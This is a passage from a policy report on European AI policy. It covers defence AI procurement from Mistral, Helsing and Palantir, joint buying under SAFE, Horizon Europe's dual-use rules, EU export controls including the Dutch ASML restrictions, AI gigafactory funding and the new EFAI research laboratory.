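The national purchase closest to frontier AI is France's framework agreement with Mistral, which the armed forces ministry announced in January 2026. It gives the country's forces and several defence-related research bodies access to the company's models. The models run on French infrastructure, and the ministry's AI agency oversees their use. The agreement gives a European model developer a military customer. France could arrange it without consulting any other member state because the buyer, the supplier and the infrastructure were all French.

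Germany has spent more on AI inside weapons. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders for attack drones from two young companies, Helsing and Stark, worth about 270 million euros each. Germany had earlier chosen Helsing's software for a version of the Eurofighter jet that detects and jams enemy radar.

Helsing is the best known of a new group of European defence AI companies. It raised 600 million euros in June 2025 at a valuation of 12 billion, according to deeptech.build's *AI in Defence*. Quantum Systems, also from the Munich area, makes reconnaissance drones. In a brief, the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS, 2026) calls such companies "neo-primes". A prime is a large contractor, such as Lockheed Martin, that builds complex weapons for governments. Neo-primes do some of the same work but specialise in AI for intelligence, targeting,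 command and logistics.

Other governments have turned to Palantir, an American company whose software combines information from many sources so that analysts and commanders can search it and act on it. Spain's defence ministry bought Palantir software for military intelligence in 2023, and Poland's defence ministry signed a letter of intent with the company in October 2025. NATO has bought a Palantir system for its own headquarters.

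Some European politicians now see dependence on US suppliers as a risk. According to the ICDS, the Dutch State Secretary for Defence wants a ready-to-use replacement for Palantir, and a British parliamentary report described such dependence as an "unacceptable point of weakness". These worries grew in June 2026, when a US export order took two leading Anthropic models offline for 18 days.

Replacing Palantir with a European company would remove only part of the dependence. The ICDS divides AI into three layers: infrastructure such as data centres and chips, models, and applications. Neo-primes work mostly on applications and rely on other companies for the rest. Anduril, an American neo-prime, has worked with OpenAI on defences against drones. A European company could sell a similar product and still rely on an American model or data centre.

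American companies also have a much larger home customer. Anduril and Palantir formed a partnership in December 2024 and are competing for a US defence budget of 900 billion dollars in 2026, according to the French research institute Ifri (2026). President Trump wants to raise it to 1.5 trillion by 2027. A European rival has to win over several ministries to reach a market even half that size.

### Does joint buying create enough demand for a European defence AI industry?

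Supporters of joint procurement argue that pooled orders would give European companies the scale they lack. The European Parliament's *European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026), a study written before the five projects were chosen, argues that such projects could pool demand and streamline supply chains. SAFE steers orders towards European suppliers. It lets a country join another's existing contract if the supplier agrees and a SAFE loan pays for part of the purchase, so a product that succeeds in one army could spread to others without a new competition.

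The sums that might reach AI are much smaller. If 1% of the full 150 billion euros went to AI, that would be 1.5 billion, or about 300 million a year from 2026 to 2030. Private investors put 2.5 billion into European defence technology in 2025, according to a sponsored article in Sifted. DECODER, the joint project most likely to need AI, would spend about 500 to 700 million a year if governments spread its budget evenly from 2027 to 2033. That money must also pay for airframes, counter-drone equipment and factories for 28 countries. Germany's first orders from Helsing and Stark total about 540 million, roughly what DECODER would spend in a year.

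Defence start-ups also need a clear and predictable purchasing calendar to expand, according to Oxford Analytica. SAFE gives them a few years of higher spending, but its loans end in 2030 and its AI budget is unknown. Sifted points to other obstacles, including a shortage of capital for companies that have outgrown their first investors.

The claim is therefore weak for AI so far. National orders and private investment are building the European industry, and joint purchases add to them. The claim is stronger for drones, where 26 member states have agreed on a common project and companies can sell the same hardware to many of them.

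More demand for military applications would also do little to create a European frontier laboratory, because it could raise sales for American model developers as easily as for Mistral. SAFE's design rule makes this less likely for weapons, but France's agreement supports a model developer more directly than any of the joint schemes.

### Does joint buying deliver technology too late?

Critics object that joint purchases take so long that the technology is obsolete when it arrives. SAFE's payments seem to support them. The Council adopted the regulation in May 2025, and Bulgaria and Latvia received their first payments 15 months later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU defence funding begins as Bulgaria and Latvia receive €1b boost* (2026). France received its first payment, of 2.3 billion euros, 18 months after the adoption, according to the European Commission's *France receives first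 €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument* (2026). By then, an AI model that a government chose when the regulation was adopted would have fallen further behind the frontier than Chinese models have been at any time since 2023.

A government can sign a contract with its own money and later use a loan from SAFE, the EU's defence loan programme, and existing contracts can also qualify. SAFE treats every purchase as urgent, which lets governments negotiate directly with companies without publishing a notice. These rules remove some of the usual delay, and two countries can agree more quickly than 20.

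The five joint projects are more exposed to the criticism. Their timetables end between 2033 and 2045, and the European Parliament's study identifies different national planning cycles, uncertain financing and uneven technology as obstacles to such projects. A group that fixed its AI requirements in 2027 for delivery in the 2030s would almost certainly receive an outdated system.

National purchasing can be slow as well as joint purchasing. A 2025 paper published by the Council of the EU calls for a "fundamental change of mindset and procedures inherited from peace time" among governments, companies and Union institutions. It draws on Ukraine's experience, where battlefield advantage depends on how quickly forces can adapt their equipment as well as how advanced it is. Comparing delivery times for similar AI systems bought jointly and nationally would be a fair test of whether joint purchasing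 is slower, but governments do not publish these figures.

The terms of the contract may matter more than the number of buyers. If a contract covers only a fixed version of a program, the software starts to become outdated as soon as the buyers sign, while a contract that includes regular updates can keep it current even if the negotiations were slow. SAFE's design rule helps with this as well as with sovereignty, because a contractor with the authority to replace a foreign model can also replace an outdated one.

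Updates are another source of delay when several countries share a system. Each new version may need security checks and testing, and ten armies could each require their own approval. The European Defence Agency's plan for AI includes common frameworks for testing and evaluation, according to NetLaw. If ministries accepted one another's test results, a jointly bought system could be updated almost as quickly as a national one.

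## Dual-use rules for research and exports

The Union's legal division between civilian and military matters fits AI badly, because a hospital and an army can use the same model. European law calls such technology dual-use, and the European Commission's *What are dual-use technologies?* page gives AI as an example. Research rules determine which dual-use projects can receive money from the common budget, while export rules determine which dual-use products companies need permission to sell outside the Union.

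### The civilian-only rule in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, began with about 95 billion euros, roughly 13 times what remains in the European Defence Fund (EDF). Article 7(1) of its founding regulation requires the projects it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications.

According to the European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024), the Commission proposed in 2018 that Horizon Europe projects should focus on civil uses, though not exclusively, and Parliament and the Council then made the focus exclusive. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, already had a civilian-only clause. When they made the change, lawmakers were also creating the European Defence Fund (EDF), which gave military research its own budget. The Commission describes the outcome as a deliberate political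 choice to keep civil and military research apart, with different participants, rules and customers. The separation also made it easier to keep Horizon open to universities in many non-member countries, while the EDF excluded nearly all of them.

The rule applies to a project's aims. A proposal that includes a defence application is ineligible, but armed forces can later use the results of a project with purely civilian aims.

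Euresearch's *Topic Preview* (2026) lists the "EU Frontier AI Initiative", a call that opened in October 2026 with a single grant of 15 million euros for methods of scaling up high-performance models. A consortium could propose software that lets developers train one model across several computing centres. An army could use the same software to train a model for planning air strikes. The consortium can win the grant if it proposes to test the software on a model for medical research, but adding a test on an army's data makes the whole proposal ineligible.

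An arms manufacturer can join the consortium as long as its work in the project is purely civilian. Mistral, which supplies the French armed forces, could join on the same terms. Once the consortium publishes its method, any defence ministry can use it. The grant is less than 2% of the projected cost of one of the largest training runs.

Civil research also includes some security work. Horizon Europe funds tools for police and border guards, among other security research, and classifies some of the results. A mathematician working on better training algorithms, by contrast, may have no application in mind. The rule causes the most difficulty between these cases, when a company wants to sell a working product to both civil and military customers.

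### The exceptions adopted in 2025

The Commission reopened the question in January 2024, arguing that defence technology increasingly comes from the civilian sector, where private investment is higher and development faster. Companies could not get money for military products from the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, which offers start-ups grants and equity investment. Defence ministries could not apply for the money that Horizon offers to public bodies buying innovative products.

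Technology could still cross between the two budgets, but only through a new application. The EDF ran "spin-in" calls for companies adapting civilian technology for armed forces. Since 2023, another EIC scheme had accepted proposals that built on defence projects, if they aimed only at civilian uses. A start-up with civilian funding for its drone software therefore needed a separate defence grant to adapt it for an army, and faced the delays of an EDF call.

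The European Commission set out three options:

- keep the existing law and coordinate the civil and defence programmes better;
- remove the word "exclusive" from selected parts of the programme that follows Horizon Europe;
- create a separate programme for dual-use research.

It assumed that any change in the law would wait for the next budget period, but lawmakers acted sooner. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), they made a "targeted exception" to Article 7(1) for two EIC schemes, which they justified by the war in Ukraine and the EDF's lack of scale, flexibility and speed. Parliament approved the text by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on 'mini-omnibus' of legislative amendments* (2025). The regulation followed the ordinary legislative procedure, so no single government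 could veto it. It took effect on 23 December 2025.

The table shows where each part of the reform stood in early December 2026.

| Programme | Status | Military uses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Horizon Europe, including joint AI research | In force until the end of 2027 | None in the project itself |
| EIC Accelerator | Exception in force | Potential dual-use applications, if the project also advances a civilian use |
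| EIC's STEP Scale-up scheme, which buys shares in growing companies | Exception in force | Critical defence technologies |
| Digital Europe, which pays for the spread of digital technology | Amendment in force | Dual-use projects under all the programme's objectives |
| Horizon Europe for 2028–34 | Under negotiation | Dual-use projects throughout, in the Council's version |
| Defence support from the EIC for 2028–34 | Under negotiation | Defence applications up to a spending cap, in the Council's version |

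In June 2026 the Commission changed the EIC's work programme to put the exceptions into practice. Companies developing dual-use AI can now apply for grants of up to 2.5 million euros and equity investments of up to 30 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. Ukrainet's *The European Innovation Council (EIC) is to also fund defence and dual-use* (2026) reports a further call worth 100 million euros, about a tenth of what the EDF awards in a year, for defence companies that want to expand. Funding on this scale could help companies like the young drone makers that sell to Germany, but not a frontier laboratory. The EIC's largest equity investment would have covered less than 2% of the 1.7 billion euros that Mistral raised in a single round in September 2025.

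The defence money also has stricter conditions on where companies are based and who owns them. Only companies in the Union, Ukraine and associated countries of the European Economic Area, such as Norway, can apply to the scale-up scheme for defence technology, so British and Swiss companies are excluded. As with the EDF, an eligible company with an owner from outside these areas needs guarantees approved by its host government. For dual-use projects in the Accelerator, the Commission can apply similar limits to a particular call.

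### What is still under negotiation for 2028

Under the regulation, these exceptions do not settle the rules for the next research programme. The Commission proposed those rules in July 2025, along with a budget of 175 billion euros for 2028 to 2034. It had earlier suggested that only the EIC would be exempt from the civilian-only rule, but the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, then confirmed that the whole programme would support dual-use projects, according to Science Business.

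Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that research ministers accepted the principle of dual-use projects in September 2025, on condition that the Commission applied it in a limited way. By June 2026 their position had become bolder. Under Article 5 of the text in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the programme would be "dual-use by design". Some calls would be only for dual-use technologies, and projects in open calls could also include dual-use work. Military research would stay in a separate programme.

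According to a covering note from the Council of the EU, the EIC could also support advanced technology with a focus on defence, up to a capped share of the innovation budget, but the note does not give the cap. The proposed innovation budget is 38.8 billion euros, so a 5% cap, for example, would allow almost 2 billion over seven years, well above the 100 million in the current call.

The Council's agreement is only a negotiating position. It leaves out everything that depends on the Union's long-term budget, including the 16.9 billion euros proposed for joint digital research, the part of the programme most likely to fund AI. Governments can approve the research rules by qualified majority but must agree on the budget unanimously. One government could therefore delay the reform by holding up the budget, although it could not veto the dual-use clause.

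Parliament is also behind schedule. Its industry and research committee voted on 10 November, two months later than the Council had expected in its note. The committee adopted its position by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, and asked for 200 billion euros, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Talks with the Council can start only after the full Parliament has approved that mandate and member states have settled theirs, including the level of funding. In late November members of Parliament were still debating the long-term budget negotiations, according to the European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). "Dual-use by design" has no legal force until the three institutions agree.

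### Does the separation waste money?

Supporters of the reform say the Union pays twice for similar work and fails to use the results. The European Commission says other parts of the world have organisations dedicated to turning civilian inventions into military ones, while European inventions often lack a first customer. Eszter Lakos, a Hungarian member of Parliament, told Science Business that Europe should broaden its approach after 40 years of purely civilian research.

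There is little evidence that separating civilian and defence research has been wasteful. In 2024 the European Commission did not estimate how much money the separation had cost or how many good proposals it had excluded, and it said that the possible civilian spin-offs from EU defence research were still largely unexplored. The argument for relaxing the separation is strongest for start-ups. There is little point in asking a company that sells the same navigation software to farmers and armies to describe only half its market. The 2025 exceptions also filled a gap, because the EDF could not buy shares in such a company. The argument is weaker for university research on AI, because armed forces can already use published methods whoever paid for them.

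Many universities accept some dual-use research but want limits. In a response to the white paper, ALLEA (2024), the federation of European academies, asked for an unambiguous definition of dual-use and a guarantee that money for civilian research would not go to defence. According to ERA Portal Austria (2026), the League of European Research Universities (LERU) wants research with mainly military uses to stay in programmes such as the EDF, and wants assurance that researchers will not have to emphasise military applications to win grants. This worry is plausible for AI, since a team working on the reliability of language models may add a military scenario to improve its bid if a call gives credit for defence potential.

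The definition of dual-use matters because the term can cover almost everything in AI. CESAER (2026), an association of technical universities, complains that officials apply it too loosely and inconsistently. The dual-use export law covers anything that can serve both civilian and military purposes, which describes every general-purpose model. In 2024 the European Investment Bank used a narrower test, counting a project as dual-use only if it expected most of its revenue from civilian customers, but the bank has since dropped that test. The Council's text for 2028 defines about 30 terms, including "deep tech" and "research security", but does not define dual-use.

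The universities' best argument is that defence applications tend to bring security conditions, which can restrict collaboration. LERU wants Britain and Switzerland, which both have strong AI research groups, to keep their place in the programme. If the Commission treated most AI calls as dual-use and applied the ownership limits widely, the Union could lose more in expertise than it gained in defence funding. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) credits the Council's text with several improvements but still has concerns about the programme's openness. The Commission could reduce this risk by applying the limits only to calls for defence technology. The 2025 exceptions come close to this, because the limits are compulsory for defence technology in the scale-up scheme but optional for dual-use projects in the Accelerator.

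### One export list, 27 licensing authorities

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. It applies directly in every member state but leaves the most important decisions to national governments.

The first annex of the EU's dual-use regulation lists several hundred items with their technical specifications. The Commission updates the list each year, following agreements in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. A company that wants to send a listed item outside the Union applies for a licence from the authorities in the country where it is based. Those authorities weigh the buyer, the likely use and their own foreign and security policy. Sending software or technical data by email also counts as an export.

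Governments must tell one another when they refuse a licence. If a company elsewhere in the Union asks to make an essentially identical sale within three years, its government must consult the one that refused. The consulting government can still approve the sale, but must explain why. Neither the Commission nor the Council can grant a licence or overrule a refusal.

Governments also have three ways to control items that are not on the common list:

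- Under Article 4, a government can tell a company that it needs a licence because the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo.
- Under Article 9, a government can adopt its own list for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission, but it does not need the Commission's approval.
- Under Article 10, a government can use another member state's published list to require a licence for a particular export.

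Article 10 reduces a weakness of national lists. Because most goods move freely within the Union, a buyer might otherwise obtain a machine through a neighbouring country that does not control it. The article allows that neighbour to act but does not require it to.

Since 2023, several member states, including the Netherlands, Spain, France, Italy and Germany, have added national controls on quantum computers, advanced chips or the equipment to make them. An exporter may therefore need a licence in one member state for a product that a competitor can ship from another without a licence.

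### The Dutch controls on ASML

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, so a factory with DUV machines has to expose the same layer several times to get a similar result, which is slower and wastes more chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's leading AI chips, relies on EUV machines. Whoever controls ASML's exports therefore has some control over who can make the hardware for frontier AI.

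| Date | Decision | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Allowed ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer to lapse | Netherlands |
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making technology to China | United States |
| September 2023 | Required licences for the newest DUV immersion machines | Netherlands |
| Around the end of 2023 | Partly withdrew a licence for some of these machines | Netherlands |
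| September 2024 | Required licences for two older DUV models | Netherlands |
| April 2025 | Required licences for more measuring and inspection equipment | Netherlands |

#### Who decided, and under what pressure

The Dutch cabinet made the decisions, and the United States pressed for the main ones. EUV machines were already on the common list, so the Dutch government could stop the first sale without a new law. American officials had lobbied it for months before the licence lapsed. The types of DUV machine that China was buying were not on the list. After restricting its own companies in October 2022, the United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, the other main suppliers. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

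In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that national security required new controls as soon as possible and that the Netherlands would adopt a national list under Article 9. The letter named neither China nor ASML. The controls require a licence for exports to any destination outside the Union, so the government can approve a sale to Taiwan and refuse a sale of the same machine to a Chinese factory.

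Washington also had legal leverage because ASML's machines contain American components. In October 2023 the United States used this to claim authority over exports of two older DUV models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government regained the decision in September 2024 by adding the same models to its own control list, which let ASML apply for permission to The Hague instead of Washington.

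American pressure only partly explains Dutch export policy. Dutch officials had their own concerns about Chinese military use, and they kept licensing ASML's less advanced machines against the wishes of some American politicians. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, which gave the Dutch government a strong economic reason to limit the controls.

#### What the Union could and could not do

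The Commission had no veto over the Dutch measure. It could have sued if the Netherlands had gone beyond the grounds allowed in the regulation, but governments have wide discretion over public security. In two German cases from 1995, *Werner* and *Leifer*, the Court of Justice held that restrictions on dual-use exports fall under the common trade policy, but that Union law let governments impose them to protect their security.

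Nor could the Commission easily have replaced the Dutch list with a European one. There were three possible routes:

- The Commission can update the common list on its own, but only to reflect commitments that governments have made in the international groups. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member.
- Parliament and the Council could have amended the regulation by majority, but an ordinary law usually takes more than a year.
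- The Council could have adopted sanctions against China, which would have needed unanimity.

The Netherlands could act within months because it needed nobody else's agreement. The Americans negotiated in Washington with the Dutch government because it could refuse the export licence. The Union was not part of those talks, despite its exclusive power over trade.

The Union later regained some common control. In September 2025 the Commission added quantum computers, advanced computing chips and several kinds of chip-making equipment to the common list. Russia had blocked formal agreement on these controls in Wassenaar, so the Commission relied on the support that member states had already given them. In the same year it recommended that governments consult one another before adopting national lists, but this is not binding. The Union can therefore make a control common once governments agree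 on it, but has much less power to start or prevent one.

One member state's export controls may still have consequences for the others. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its rules, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. China did not limit the measure to the Netherlands, so companies throughout the Union needed Chinese licences.

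#### Effect on the race

The restrictions have made advanced chips harder to produce in China but have not stopped production. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone with DUV machines, which required extra exposures. Chinese factories also bought large numbers of the machines they could still get. Chinese AI models still trail American ones by some months.

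That gap does not show how much the Dutch controls matter, because American limits on sales of finished AI chips took effect at about the same time. Chinese developers have also trained on foreign chips they bought before the rules tightened or rented abroad. ASML's machines should matter more as those supplies age, because China will then depend more on what its own factories can make.

### Does the Union control AI model weights?

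A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The common list, as updated in 2025, covers advanced computing chips but has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, so Mistral would not normally need a licence to send the weights of an unpublished model to a data centre in the Gulf.

A government could still require a licence under Article 4 if it learned that the buyer planned one of the military uses listed there. Software specially designed or modified for weapons comes under the separate rules on arms exports, which national governments also apply. A targeting system built on a general-purpose model could therefore need an arms export licence even though the original model did not.

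Open-weight models are harder to control. The common list exempts software and technology in the public domain, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so listing model weights would not necessarily cover models that developers publish for free download. Even if it did, a licence requirement would come too late once people had copied the files. A rule that covered only the export of weights would also not apply to remote access, because a customer who uses a model over the internet receives answers while the weights stay on the supplier's servers.

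The United States went further in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a level that only the largest training runs reached. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before most of its requirements took effect. The US government can still restrict access by individual order, as it did in June 2026.

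Any European government could control exports of model weights through a national list. France would be the obvious candidate because Mistral is based there, but it would have little reason to do so now, since stronger open-weight models are available from China and a French control would mainly drive customers away from Mistral. If a European company reached the frontier, the decision to restrict its exports would probably fall first to one national government, as it did with ASML. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, but that duty does not prevent them from selling the weights abroad.

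### Which rules restrain AI development

The civilian-only rule mainly affects who funds military AI projects. It does not forbid them, and a company that cannot use Horizon money can apply to the EDF, a national defence ministry or private investors. Changing the rule in 2028 would move some projects from one budget to another and might speed up a few start-ups, but it would make little difference to frontier AI because the grants are far too small to pay for a leading model. Researchers have the most at stake, because their choice of topics and foreign partners depends on the conditions attached to the money.

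Export controls on ASML's EUV machines can restrain development in China, because Chinese factories have no other supplier. They do not limit developers in the Union or the United States, whereas a restraint coalition, as defined here, would also limit its own members. The controls work more like support for the American side in the race. The Netherlands imposed them partly under pressure and partly for its own security.

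A coalition that wanted rivals to accept limits on AI could withhold ASML's lithography machines from those that refused. Few countries control anything as hard to replace. The Dutch government would have to agree to use its export licences this way, and it would face pressure from Washington, Beijing and ASML's shareholders whatever the other 26 member states preferred.

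## Computing centres and a European frontier lab

ASML's machines print the circuits of the world's best AI chips, but American companies own most of the chips. A European developer needs a large number of these chips in one place to train a frontier model. The Commission plans to provide them through AI gigafactories, computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In December 2026 seven governments added a plan for a shared research laboratory.

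### Why frontier training needs so many chips in one place

A new model starts with random weights. Developers give it a batch of text, measure how badly it predicts each next word, and adjust every weight slightly to improve those predictions. They repeat this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times.

The largest training runs take more than 10^26 calculations. A chip rated at 10^15 calculations a second, working at a third of that speed in practice, would need about 9,500 years to do that many. Developers therefore split each batch of training data among tens of thousands of chips.

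The chips training a model have to combine their results before the next batch starts. For a model with a trillion weights, this can mean exchanging trillions of bytes at every step. Cables inside one site can carry the data quickly, but the chips would spend most of their time waiting if it had to cross an ordinary connection between two countries. Developers can link sites with dedicated high-speed lines or combine the results less often, but both methods make training harder. Ten centres with 10,000 chips each are therefore much less useful for training a single large model than one centre with 100,000.

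The Union's public network has no site of that size. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the Commission and national governments buy supercomputers together, has a network of 19 "AI factories" from Finland to Spain. The largest has 25,000 advanced chips, according to a note on the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). Even if all 19 were that large, they would have only 475,000 chips in total, and many researchers and small companies share the factories' computing time. In the Council's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), ministers expected the AI factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many chips as the largest factory has.

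### The gigafactory call

Ursula von der Leyen announced the scheme in February 2025 as part of a plan to raise 200 billion euros for AI, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). The Council then had to amend EuroHPC's founding regulation because it could not support centres on this scale. It used the treaty's research articles, which let it decide by qualified majority and only consult Parliament. No delegation objected to the compromise text.

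The amendment took effect on 20 January 2026. The European Commission planned to open the call for bids by the end of March, according to its *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026), but EuroHPC opened it on 30 July. A week before bids were due on 12 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. EuroHPC is therefore unlikely to choose all the winners before the spring of 2027, two years after the announcement. By comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024.

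Consortia of companies, public bodies and investors are bidding to build and run the centres. EuroHPC and the participating governments will then buy computing time from the winners, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* describes this guaranteed public purchase as an anchor for the much larger private investment the sites need.

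#### Who pays and who gets the computing time

The Union pays up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or promises to buy computing time worth the same amount. National governments must at least match the Union's money. The consortium covers the rest and all the running costs.

For a site with 3 billion euros' worth of equipment, the Union would pay at most 510 million. If governments matched that, the consortium would have to find 1.98 billion. The consortium would also pay for electricity, which can cost two or three times as much in the Union as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

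The Union and the governments receive computing time in proportion to what they paid. In this example, the Union would control the equivalent of 17,000 chips and the governments another 17,000, while the consortium would use or sell the time on the remaining 66,000. EuroHPC must offer the Union's share free of charge to public bodies, to small and growing companies for their own innovation, and to research projects under programmes such as Horizon Europe. It may also give free time to developers of open frontier models, whom it would choose through a Union-wide competition.

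The Union's 17,000 chips would be fewer than the largest AI factory already has. A developer that wanted to train a frontier model on a whole gigafactory would have to buy most of the computing time from the consortium. The scheme therefore makes large-scale training possible in Europe without paying for it.

#### Why 10 billion euros and 1 billion are both correct

The Union describes the AI gigafactory scheme as worth about 30 billion euros. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) divides this into up to 10 billion of Union and national money and at least 20 billion from private investors. This split follows from the funding rule, because the Union and national shares of 17% each add up to about a third. Seven sites would average about 4.3 billion each, within the Council's estimate of 3 to 5 billion per site.

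*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports firm commitments of only about 1 billion euros. This is compatible with the 10 billion figure, which is a maximum. Before the call opened, governments had to promise to pay their share of any winning site on their territory, so they owe most of the national money only if EuroHPC selects a site there.

The Union's budget, which ends in 2027, limits its share. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that up to four projects could each receive as much as 500 million euros from the Union, in two phases. That is at most 2 billion, or 1 billion for the first phase if the two are equal. The ceiling on the Union's payments to EuroHPC for all its work has also risen by about 1 billion since 2021, from 3.08 to 4.12 billion, although 160 million of the new total is for quantum research.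 The 1 billion that Stan reports is therefore probably what the Union can pay from its present budget. The rest would have to wait for the 2028 budget.

Even if the Union gave all seven sites 500 million euros each, it would pay only 3.5 billion. National governments would have to supply most of the 10 billion.

The private money is the least certain part. In February 2025 the Commission spoke of a European fund of 20 billion euros for gigafactories. By July 2026, 20 billion was the amount it hoped private investors would add. The European Investment Bank has agreed to advise bidders and may lend to some of them, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*.

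#### Limits on foreign suppliers

The gigafactories should reduce European dependence on American computing, but Stan notes that their chips will still come from the United States. The regulation allows for this by requiring EuroHPC to rely on European suppliers "as far as possible" while still using the best components. EuroHPC can also negotiate framework contracts for advanced processors on behalf of all the sites.

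The stricter rules concern who controls a site. The company that represents a consortium must be headquartered in the Union and have European owners. Companies from outside the participating countries can join only if this does not threaten the Union's security or autonomy, though firms from a country that has signed a cooperation agreement are normally exempt. A body made up of the Commission and the governments that paid for the site must approve any change of control that affects their interests, and any computing deal with a foreign customer that raises security concerns.

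These rules do not clearly exclude American cloud companies, which could join as minority partners. In a March 2026 letter, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud provider holds a dominant position.

Ownership rules cannot guarantee the supply of chips. The American export rule that Washington withdrew in 2025 would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to 17 member states, including Poland and Portugal, while leaving the other ten largely free to buy them. A new rule could divide the Union in the same way, and a gigafactory has to replace its chips every few years to stay useful.

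#### Whether armed forces can use the centres

The original 2021 regulation required EuroHPC's supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications", except in cases the Union considered essential for its security and defence. The version in force since January 2026 no longer requires a civilian focus, and the new article on gigafactories has no civilian-only rule either.

Military users could therefore get computing time in three ways, each with a different gatekeeper:

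- **From the consortium.** A defence ministry or a company such as Helsing could buy time like any other customer, unless the site's contract with EuroHPC forbids it.
- **From a national government.** The regulation does not restrict how governments use their own share, so a government could give its time to its armed forces.
- **From the Union.** EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions, including special rules for projects "related to security". Public bodies get free access, which could include a defence ministry.

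The Union's share is the most doubtful. Some of the money behind it comes from Horizon Europe, which has a civilian-only rule. The European Defence Fund is also missing from the list of programmes whose industrial projects get free computing time, so a grant from the fund would not qualify a large arms company. The Council nevertheless added "security-use needs" to the purposes that EuroHPC's technology should serve, which suggests ministers expected some use of this kind.

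Secrecy may matter more than the law. An army would not want to process classified data in a building it shares with commercial customers. France runs Mistral's models for its forces on national infrastructure, and other governments with similar concerns would probably prefer a separate system.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than 1 billion euros in initial funding. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens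 lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years.

EFAI will also have 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). A GPU is the type of chip most AI developers use, and a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 chips running all year.

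The table shows how long different centres would take to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations if they did nothing else, at the chip speed assumed earlier. Newer chips are several times faster, which would shorten all the times.

| Computing resource | Chips | Days for the run |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's yearly allowance | 11,400 | 305 |
| Largest existing AI factory | 25,000 | 139 |
| One AI gigafactory | 100,000 | 35 |
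| xAI's Memphis centre in mid-2025 | About 200,000 | 17 |

EFAI's allowance is about 11% of one gigafactory's capacity and 6% of what xAI had in Memphis in 2025. American companies have since started building much larger sites, so the gap is now wider. The laboratory also draws on public computing from several countries, and its chips may not all be in one place.

The private money comes to 160 million euros a year, a fraction of the cost of one of the largest training runs, so EFAI cannot compete with American laboratories by training larger models. Its founders have instead asked it to study new architectures, or basic model designs, including models of the physical world. Researchers can test a new design on a small scale, and 11,400 chips are enough for many such experiments. If one experiment produced a model that learned as well with a tenth of the computing power, Europe's shortage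 of chips would matter much less.

This plan is a weak way to gain a lead because EFAI will do open research. A laboratory with 20 times as many chips could read about a better design and be the first to train a large model with it. Google published the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Open research could still help Europe by training specialists, keeping researchers from moving abroad and giving companies such as Mistral early experience with a new design.

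### Mistral as a model developer

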